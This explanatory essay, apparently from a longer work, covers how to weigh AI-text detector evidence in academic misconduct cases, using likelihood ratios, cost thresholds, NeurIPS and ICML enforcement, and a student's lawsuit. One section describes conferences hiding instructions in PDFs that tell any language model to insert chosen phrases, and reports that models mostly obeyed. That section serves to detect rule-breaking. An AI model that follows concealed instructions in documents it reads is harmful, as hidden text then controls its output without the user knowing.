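Consider an invented case. A student hands in a 4,500-word history essay on a course that lets students correct their English with AI but not generate text. The student says that the essay began as notes in a notebook and that a chatbot corrected the English of the finished draft. The detector flags 13 of the 15 windows. A careless report might read:

> The essay is 87% AI-generated, so there is only a 13% chance that the student wrote it. The detector is wrong about fewer than 1% of human texts. Em dashes, stock phrases, unusually fluent English and the fact that the student pasted in the whole text at once all confirm the result. One of the references does not exist. The evidence is consistent with the use of a chatbot, and the student has clearly cheated.

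The 87% is a share of windows, so the 13% has no basis. The 1% error rate applies to people who used no AI, but this student admits to using a chatbot. The first three signs probably have the same cause as the detector's flag. "Consistent with the use of a chatbot" is true of both accounts, and the panel should decide whether the student cheated. The report also omits the notebook.

A sound report on the same essay could read:

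> The examiner compared two hypotheses, that a chatbot wrote this essay (H₁) and that the student wrote it and a chatbot corrected the English (H₂). Before testing, the examiner chose which evidence to examine and decided to count an essay as flagged if the detector marked at least half of its windows. The comparison texts are 100 essays that a chatbot wrote on this year's questions, 50 essays by students on this course from before 2022 that the same chatbot then corrected, and 200 other student essays from those years. The detector flagged this essay, 90 of the 100 chatbot essays and 30 of the 50 corrected ones, so the likelihood ratio (LR) for the wording is 1.5 (95% range 1.2 to 1.9), which is inconclusive. The em dashes, stock phrases and fluent English probably have the same cause as the flag, so the examiner did not count them again. The file history shows that the student pasted in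 the text all at once, which is to be expected under both hypotheses, so the examiner judges its LR to be about 1. One reference does not exist. The examiner found at least one such reference in 12 of the 100 chatbot essays and in 6 of the 200 student essays, so the LR is 4 (range 1.6 to 10). The examiner gives no LR for the student's notebook, because there are no data on how often students who submit chatbot essays can produce such notes. The panel should consider the notebook separately. Together, the wording, file history and references are about 6 times more probable if a chatbot wrote the essay than if it corrected the student's draft (range 2 to 16), which is weak support for H₁ and not support for H₂. The examiner has not excluded the possibility that the student drafted some sections and the chatbot others, or that the chatbot inserted the reference while correcting the text. If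 the student's account changes, the examiner will need to evaluate the findings again.

The examiner could add a table of posteriors without choosing a row, since the panel supplies the prior:

| Panel's prior for H₁ | Posterior, LR 2 | Posterior, LR 6 | Posterior, LR 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 40% | 64% |
| 30% | 46% | 72% | 87% |
| 50% | 67% | 86% | 94% |

A panel that requires 95% certainty would not reach it in any of the nine cases. If the standard is only "more likely than not", the panel would have to settle on a prior and consider the notebook before deciding.

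The range allows for chance variation in the counts but not for every judgement. If chatbots often add false references when correcting essays, the LR of 4 is too high, so a careful examiner would check the 50 corrected essays for them.

The result would be very different if the student had denied using any AI. Suppose the detector flagged 2 of 400 unaided essays by students on the course. The LR of the flag would then be 90% / 0.5%, or 180, with a range from about 45 to 720. An LR in that range would be moderate or moderately strong support for H₁.

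### What researchers should publish

An examiner can write a sound report only if someone has published or collected the counts behind it. Many accuracy figures are unusable because they omit these counts. For example, "no errors on human text" could describe a test on 30 texts or on 30,000, and the two support very different likelihood ratios.

A study should give the number of wrong flags, texts and different writers for each kind of writing. It should also state the detector's exact version, the test date, the threshold and how the researchers counted mixed labels. If the researchers also release the score of every text, others can apply a different threshold, calibrate the scores for their own students or work out the likelihood ratio for a narrow band of scores.

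The description of the test set should let a reader judge whether the test texts resemble the disputed text. It should include who wrote the human texts, when, in what language and with what help. It should include which models and instructions the researchers used to produce the AI texts, and whether anyone edited the results. Researchers who test several detectors should also report how many human texts and how many AI texts both detectors in each pair flagged.

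## Three decisions made on such evidence

An examiner can report how strong the evidence is, and a panel can turn that into a posterior probability. The decision to reject the paper or fail the student is separate, and depends on both that probability and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### When to act

Let p be the posterior probability that the writer broke the rule, W the cost of a wrong accusation, and M the cost of a miss, which means letting a real breach pass. An accusation does harm only if the writer is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Accusing is therefore the better choice when:

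p / (1 − p) > W / M

The left side is the posterior odds. If a wrong accusation is ten times as bad as a miss, the panel needs odds above 10 to 1, or a probability above about 91%. The threshold is about 67% if a wrong accusation is twice as bad, and about 99% if it is 100 times as bad. Because the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio (LR), dividing the required odds by the prior odds gives the LR that the evidence has to exceed.

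| Prior | LR needed if W/M is 2 | If W/M is 10 | If W/M is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198 | 990 | 9,900 |
| 10% | 18 | 90 | 900 |
| 30% | 4.7 | 23 | 233 |

Nobody can measure W and M the way a tester measures a false positive rate (FPR), but a panel can agree on a rough ratio of the two before it sees the score.

A panel can also ask the writer for drafts before deciding. Suppose W is 10, M is 1, and an inquiry always settles the matter but takes up everyone's time, a loss of 0.3. Asking then has the lowest expected loss for any posterior between 30% and 97%. Real inquiries don't always settle the matter, which narrows that range, but accusing a writer with no chance to reply still requires far more certainty than asking for drafts.

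The relative harm of false flags and misses can also decide which detector to use. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and trained a detector on each version's rewrites. Flagging an abstract if any of the 23 detectors fired caught 98.6% of the rewrites by the newest model, Meta's Muse-Glimmer, but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all the rewrites flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

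Suppose Muse-Glimmer wrote 200 of 1,000 abstracts. The 23 detectors together would miss about 3 and wrongly flag 95, while the single detector would miss 68 and wrongly flag 6. If a wrong accusation has a weight (W) of 10 and a miss has a weight (M) of 1, the weighted errors total about 955 for the 23 detectors and 132 for the single detector. The 23 detectors would be the better choice only if a wrong accusation mattered less than about three quarters as much as a miss.

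### NeurIPS: papers rejected on a score

NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a view. In 2026 the track's rules required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes. The chairs ran Pangram 3.3.2 on 969 submissions, rejected 178 (18.4%), and asked for evidence that another 123 (12.7%) followed the rules.

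On the default settings, the program flagged every window in 28.2% of the submissions, giving them a score of 100%. The chairs found this surprisingly high and compared it with other collections, including papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Those papers resemble position papers in style and content.

| Papers | Score of 50% or more | 90% or more | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
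| FAccT 2022 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FAccT 2025 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| NeurIPS position papers 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |

The most useful row is FAccT 2022, because its 159 authors or teams wrote before ChatGPT existed. The other rows alone would be circular, since the only evidence that those papers contain AI text comes from Pangram. None of the 159 reached 50%, so by the 3/n rule the false positive rate is below about 1.9%. Even at that limit, Pangram would wrongly flag about 18 of the 969 submissions. Nakajima and Mizuno's test of the same version gives a tighter limit. Pangram labelled 1 of 5,000 older human abstracts as AI-generated, so the rate is at most about 0.11%, or one submission in this track.

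Unlike the submissions, the older papers had already passed review, and unreviewed papers may vary more in style. Their authors also could not have used ChatGPT for copy-editing, which the 2026 rules allowed. The comparison shows that Pangram rarely flags unaided writing, but a policy that permits copy-editing needs a reference population of copy-edited papers.

#### Shorter windows

A flagged window may include human-written sentences, so the chairs reran the program with shorter windows of about 100 and 50 words. They tested each setting on ten papers they had ChatGPT write.

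| Window | Average score of the ten ChatGPT papers | Papers scoring 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| About 100 words | 91% | 7 of 10 |
| About 50 words | 61.8% | 0 of 10 |

They chose the 100-word windows, and the share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Lower sensitivity explains only part of the fall. If ChatGPT had written every submission that scored at least 90% on the default setting, about seven in ten of them would still have done so with the shorter windows, which is 30% of all submissions. The rest of the fall suggests that many of these submissions mixed human and AI passages, or came from models whose text Pangram recognises less well in short passages.

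The change made the chairs' decisions more cautious. But they reported their best evidence, the FAccT comparison, only for default windows, so the 1.9% limit doesn't strictly apply to the scores they acted on.

#### Twelve uses of AI, ten texts

To find out which kinds of AI use Pangram flags, the chairs took a random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022. They had GPT-5.5 process the passages in 12 ways. Some were clearly allowed, such as correcting spelling, and some were borderline, such as translation or heavy line editing. Others were clearly forbidden, such as writing a passage from a one-sentence plan. Pangram flagged the forbidden versions and none of the allowed ones. When GPT-5.5 completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the AI had written 20% or less.

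These results match the policy closely, but zero flags in ten passages is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so small a test.) Testing several kinds of permitted edit does not make the sample much larger, because each test uses the same ten passages. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the more heavily polished abstracts in Karr and colleagues' test, and an author may not know whether a chatbot's edits go beyond what the policy permits.

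This uncertainty could change the decision in a case. Suppose the prior probability of a forbidden use is 30% and every paper with a forbidden use gets a high score. If 1% of permitted papers also get one, a high score has an LR of 100 and the posterior is about 98%. If 26% do, the LR is 3.8 and the posterior is 62%, below the 91% that a cost ratio of 10 requires. The 26% is unlikely, because a whole paper gets a high score only if the program flags most of its windows. But the windows are not independent, because one chatbot edited them all in the same way, and the chairs did not test whole copy-edited papers.

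#### Adding other signs to the score

The chairs then joined the scores to other facts about the authors.

| Pangram score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | Author has several solo papers, or an author has another rejected paper | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
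| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

With the 100-word windows, about 123 submissions scored at least 90%, but only 77 appear in the top row. The chairs presumably counted the rest under one of the other conditions. Of the 178 rejections, 101 appear in rows that required an additional sign, so it matters how strong those signs are as evidence.

Pangram's score was a condition of every rejection, so another rejection of the same author isn't independent evidence. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Pangram gives a high score to the second paper of 80% of authors who had AI write their first. Suppose it also does so for 60% of innocent authors whose first paper it wrongly flagged, because their style or editing tool hasn't changed. The second score then has an LR of 80/60, or about 1.3. An analyst who used the general limit of 1.9% instead of 60% for the innocent authors would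 get 42. This is the grouping problem again, because both flags have the same cause.

The added rejection can also concern a different writer. If two papers share a co-author but different colleagues drafted them, the rejection of one is little evidence about who wrote the other. It is stronger evidence if the shared author drafted both, so the chairs would need to know who did the writing.

Submitting several solo papers in one year is a better kind of sign, because it doesn't depend on Pangram. AI makes it much easier to produce many papers alone. But some people wrote several papers a year before chatbots, and the chairs gave no figures for how common this was. They could have counted multiple solo submissions in 2022 and used that rate as the denominator.

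A declaration of no AI use is weak evidence about origin, and may even point towards AI authorship. Suppose that 70% of authors who wrote their own papers declare no AI use or leave the question blank, and that 60% of authors whose papers an AI wrote do the same. The LR is then 60/70, or 0.86, slightly in favour of a human author. But the declaration also changes the alternative hypothesis. An author who says that no AI touched the paper can't explain the score by permitted copy-editing, so the comparison is with unaided writing. Unaided writing rarely scores 50%, so a lower threshold is reasonable. A high score would mainly be evidence that the declaration was false. This argument doesn't apply to authors who made no declaration, because they haven't ruled out copy-editing, but the rules required a statement and leaving it out may itself be a breach.

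#### Words or ideas

Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a statistics blog, applied the cost rule to this case. In the example, 40% of authors write their own papers, 40% leave both the thinking and the writing to AI, and 20% have ideas of their own that an AI writes up. Only the 40% who leave the thinking to AI deserve rejection. Pangram flags both groups of AI-written papers and almost nothing else, so the probability that a flagged paper deserves rejection is:

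40 / (40 + 20) ≈ 67%

If a wrong rejection is twice as bad as a miss, the threshold for rejecting is 67%, the same as the posterior, so the decision could go either way. If 25% of authors have an AI write up their own ideas, the posterior falls to 62% and the flag alone is not enough to reject. If a wrong rejection is ten times as bad as a miss, the flag alone is enough only when no more than 4% of authors do this.

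The same flag is nearly conclusive evidence that a paper broke the rule the chairs actually wrote. That rule covers the wording, so an author who had AI write up original ideas also broke it. With an FPR of 1 in 10,000, the probability that a flagged paper in the example broke the rule is above 99.99%. Jessica suspects that outside teaching and a few similar settings, people mostly care about who controlled the ideas. The chairs answer that reviewers can't tell whether an author checked and controlled the AI's text, and that the research community shouldn't have to bear the burden of finer distinctions. In terms of the cost rule, they consider a miss a serious error.

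The evidence requested was again more about ideas than wording. Authors had until 15 June 2026 to supply a version history that included the paper before AI edits, just after the largest AI edits, and in its final form. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substantive content and that people had checked its changes. Someone who wrote a full draft and had a chatbot reword every sentence might meet these requirements, although the rule on wording forbade such rewording. There was normally no appeal for the 178 rejected papers, some of which may have had the same kind of record.

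A version history that shows gradual work is strong evidence in an author's favor, but the lack of one is weaker evidence against them, because some people write in programs that keep no history. The June newsletter from NeurIPS (2026) repeats the numbers of rejections and requests but does not give the outcome of any request. The share of the 123 who proved that they had complied would be the best available estimate of how often a score between 80% and 90% was misleading.

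Authors who passed the check hadn't necessarily followed the rule. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, the share of rewrites that Pangram 3.3.2 labelled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released after the NeurIPS decisions. It also varied by subject, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. Two authors who broke the rule in the same way could therefore get different results if they used different chatbots.

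### ICML: phrases drawn at random

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, dealt with AI-written peer reviews in 2026 without a writing-style detector. Reviewers worked under one of two policies. One banned language models except for incidental use in tools such as spelling checkers. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban.

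Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* how they enforced the ban. For each submitted paper, they drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would usually submit a review containing both phrases.

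The organisers found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and a person checked every case. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing because they had submitted papers. ICML rejected 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions, and deleted the 795 reviews.

#### Why the error rate is known

To find the FPR of a stylistic sign, an analyst has to study how people write. The hidden phrases make this unnecessary, because the conference chose them by lottery. Take any review that a person wrote without AI, and suppose it happens to contain K of the 170,000 phrases. The probability that the lottery picked two of those K is:

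K × (K − 1) / (170,000 × 169,999)

If K is 8, this is about 1 in 500 million. The conference had roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, so the chance of wrongly flagging at least one of them would be about 0.0001. The organisers calculated the same figure for the real reviews, without needing to assume that every review contains eight phrases.

A formal style, a second language or a habit picked up from chatbots can change which phrases a reviewer uses, but none of these affects the lottery's draw. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method, point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that a stylistic feature can be rare on average and still appear in everything one person writes, so a test based on it would falsely accuse that person every time. Because the lottery draws a new random pair for each paper, an innocent reviewer's habits would have to match a different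 pair each time for the reviewer to be accused repeatedly.

The dictionary has to be large because the conference checks so many reviews. In one of Rao and colleagues' designs, the hidden instruction gives the review's opening words, with 1,200 possible combinations. An innocent reviewer matches by chance at most once in 1,200, which could mean about 44 wrong flags among 53,000 human reviews. The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for running many tests, divides the tolerated error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any wrong flag at 1% would require an error rate of about 1 in 5 million for each review, which 1,200 combinations can't provide. Rao and colleagues built a less conservative test for smaller sets of phrases, and ICML's pairs are rare enough to meet even the Bonferroni requirement.

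The phrases could also reach an innocent review by means other than chance. A reviewer might notice the hidden text and mention it, which is why people checked each case. A software fault could match a review to the wrong paper or add text to the wrong file. If such faults caused one wrong flag in 100,000 reviews, those flags would be thousands of times as common as chance matches and would limit the LR. Even so, if the method caught only 7% of reviews written with AI, a flag would have an LR of 7% / 0.001%, or 7,000, which would raise a prior of 10% to 99.9%.

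#### What the phrases do not reveal

Finding both phrases shows that the review contains text from a chatbot that had read the paper, but not how much. The chatbot may have written every word, or the reviewer may have pasted one paragraph of its summary into a review they otherwise wrote themselves. Agarwal and colleagues claim only that each reviewer used a language model at some point, which is enough under a rule that bans all use. They make no claim about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

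*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same search flagged about 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, compared with 1.5% under the ban. ICML took no action on the reviews flagged under the permissive policy. That policy let reviewers give a paper to a chatbot and have it polish their text, so the phrases might appear whether or not a reviewer broke the rules. The LR for prohibited use against permitted polishing could therefore be close to 1.

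The method also missed most of the AI use. Agarwal and colleagues expected to catch mainly careless reviewers, since the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and easy to avoid. In tests before the deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time, but a reviewer can rewrite the answer or delete the phrases. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. If the same share of their reviews had AI help, the method caught only about 7% of those reviews (1.5 / 22.5). The absence of the phrases then has an LR of about 0.93, which lowers the probability of AI use only from 22.5% to 21.3%.

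The true share could be higher or lower than 22.5%. The survey was voluntary, with 1,486 valid responses from reviewers and senior committee members, and it excluded people the conference had caught. Kim and colleagues also ran Pangram on reviews by people they had randomly assigned to a policy. It labelled 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. Pangram reports that, in its own check of reviews from 2022, it mistook human text for lightly edited text about once in 1,000. Together, these results suggest much more AI use than the survey does, though grammar checkers, which the ban allowed, may account for some of it.

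The experiment also provides evidence of how much harm a miss does. ICML randomly moved 1,686 papers from the permissive policy to the ban and left 15,191 where they were. It accepted 27.0% of the papers it had moved and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were almost the same. By this measure, letting reviewers use AI did little damage. But the experiment compared policies, not reviews with and without AI, and many reviewers broke the ban, so it may understate the effect of AI use. Whatever the effect on scores, the organisers also had reason to punish breaches because they wanted reviewers to keep their promises.

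ICML rejected papers that may have had co-authors who took no part in the review. Even if a reviewer almost certainly used AI, the penalty may not have been fair to those co-authors.

#### Copying the method without the lottery

NeurIPS also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. Its rules let reviewers use chatbots for background research but not upload papers to them. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the instructions were to use phrases such as "The claims of the paper". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing.

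Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, shared the ICML method with the NeurIPS team. The NeurIPS committee declined to give details, saying that they would make the check less effective, so outsiders can't tell whether it drew different phrases for different papers. If every paper carried the same ordinary phrases, the error rate would no longer be known, because people write phrases like "the claims of the paper" in reviews without any help. An analyst would again need a reference population to count how often they do so.

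Some reviewers object to the traps. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argues that they treat reviewers as suspects. They also caused a new kind of error. Auer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden text to influence AI reviewers, but he withdrew the objection when he found similar text in another paper. Other reviewers may not have realised that the text was a trap. The committee told reviewers who contacted it not to penalise the papers. Shah says researchers overwhelmingly supported the method at ICML because they were tired of pasted AI reviews.

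### Newby v. Adelphi

Orion Newby, the Adelphi student in the opening section, sued the university and won in January 2026. Turnitin had given his essay a score of 100%, but Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* reports that two other AI checks had classified it as human-written.

To see what these results amount to together, suppose that all three detectors catch 90% of AI essays and wrongly flag 1% of human ones. Turnitin's flag has an LR of 90. A pass from each of the others has an LR of 10% / 99%, or about 0.1. If the results are independent, they combine to:

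90 × 0.101 × 0.101 ≈ 0.9

If the detectors' errors are independent, the three results almost cancel out, and a prior of 12% becomes a posterior of 11%. But detectors often miss the same AI texts, so the two passes may be weaker evidence than this. If the last detector misses 40% of the AI essays that the other one missed, the combined LR is about 3.7 and the posterior is 33%. Both posteriors are far below 91%. The passes would also be weaker evidence if someone had tried ten detectors and reported only the two that cleared the essay.

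The impression that the essay was "too advanced" for a first-year student adds little, since Newby's tutoring could also explain it. Interviewing the tutors and examining the files in which Newby wrote the essay would have been more useful, and Plagiarism Today notes that the university could have done both. Testimony from a tutor who had seen the argument develop over several meetings would have been much stronger evidence than another detector's result.

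Adelphi declined to re-examine the accusation and denied Newby's appeal. It treated the matter as non-disciplinary, although Newby received a zero, had to take a plagiarism course, and could be suspended or expelled for another offence. A university that calls the penalty minor will tend to underestimate W.

The judge called the decision to punish Newby "without valid basis and devoid of reason", and ordered Adelphi to reverse it and expunge his record. Newsday also reported that the judge found the allegations "completely false". The ruling settled a question of fact about one essay. Both sides agreed that having an AI write the essay would have broken the rules, so the judge did not have to decide what counts as cheating, which American courts usually leave to universities. The ruling also does not establish how often Turnitin is wrong or what evidence would have been enough.

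By contrast, the Minnesota decision that survived in court rested on several kinds of evidence, none of it from a detector. Correcting the wrong accusation in the Adelphi case took a lawsuit that cost Newby's family a six-figure sum, which few students could pay.

### Turning the detector off

Vanderbilt avoided the problem in 2023 by disabling Turnitin's AI detector. The cost rule can be used to judge such a decision. If a university treats every flag as an accusation, turning the detector off prevents all the wrong accusations but also gives up all the right ones. In that case, turning it off is the better choice if W/M exceeds the ratio of right flags to wrong ones.

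In the earlier example of 75,000 papers, if an AI wrote 1% of them, the detector would flag 675 papers correctly and about 743 wrongly. The university should then turn it off unless a wrong accusation is less serious than a miss. If an AI wrote 10%, the detector would flag 6,750 correctly and 675 wrongly, so a university that considers a wrong accusation exactly ten times as bad as a miss could equally well keep it on or turn it off.

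Better detectors change the answer for unaided writing. With an FPR of 0.031%, the upper limit from the largest independent tests, the 10% case has about 21 wrong flags, and the break-even ratio rises to about 320. But many universities allow students to improve their English with AI. Suppose students ran 5% of the honest papers through a permitted rewriting tool, and the detector flags 64% of those, as Pangram did with abstracts polished by Gemini. That adds about 2,160 wrong flags and lowers the break-even ratio to about 3. A university with such a rule could still use the detector to decide whom to ask for drafts, but at a cost ratio of 10 it should not accuse anyone based on a flag alone.
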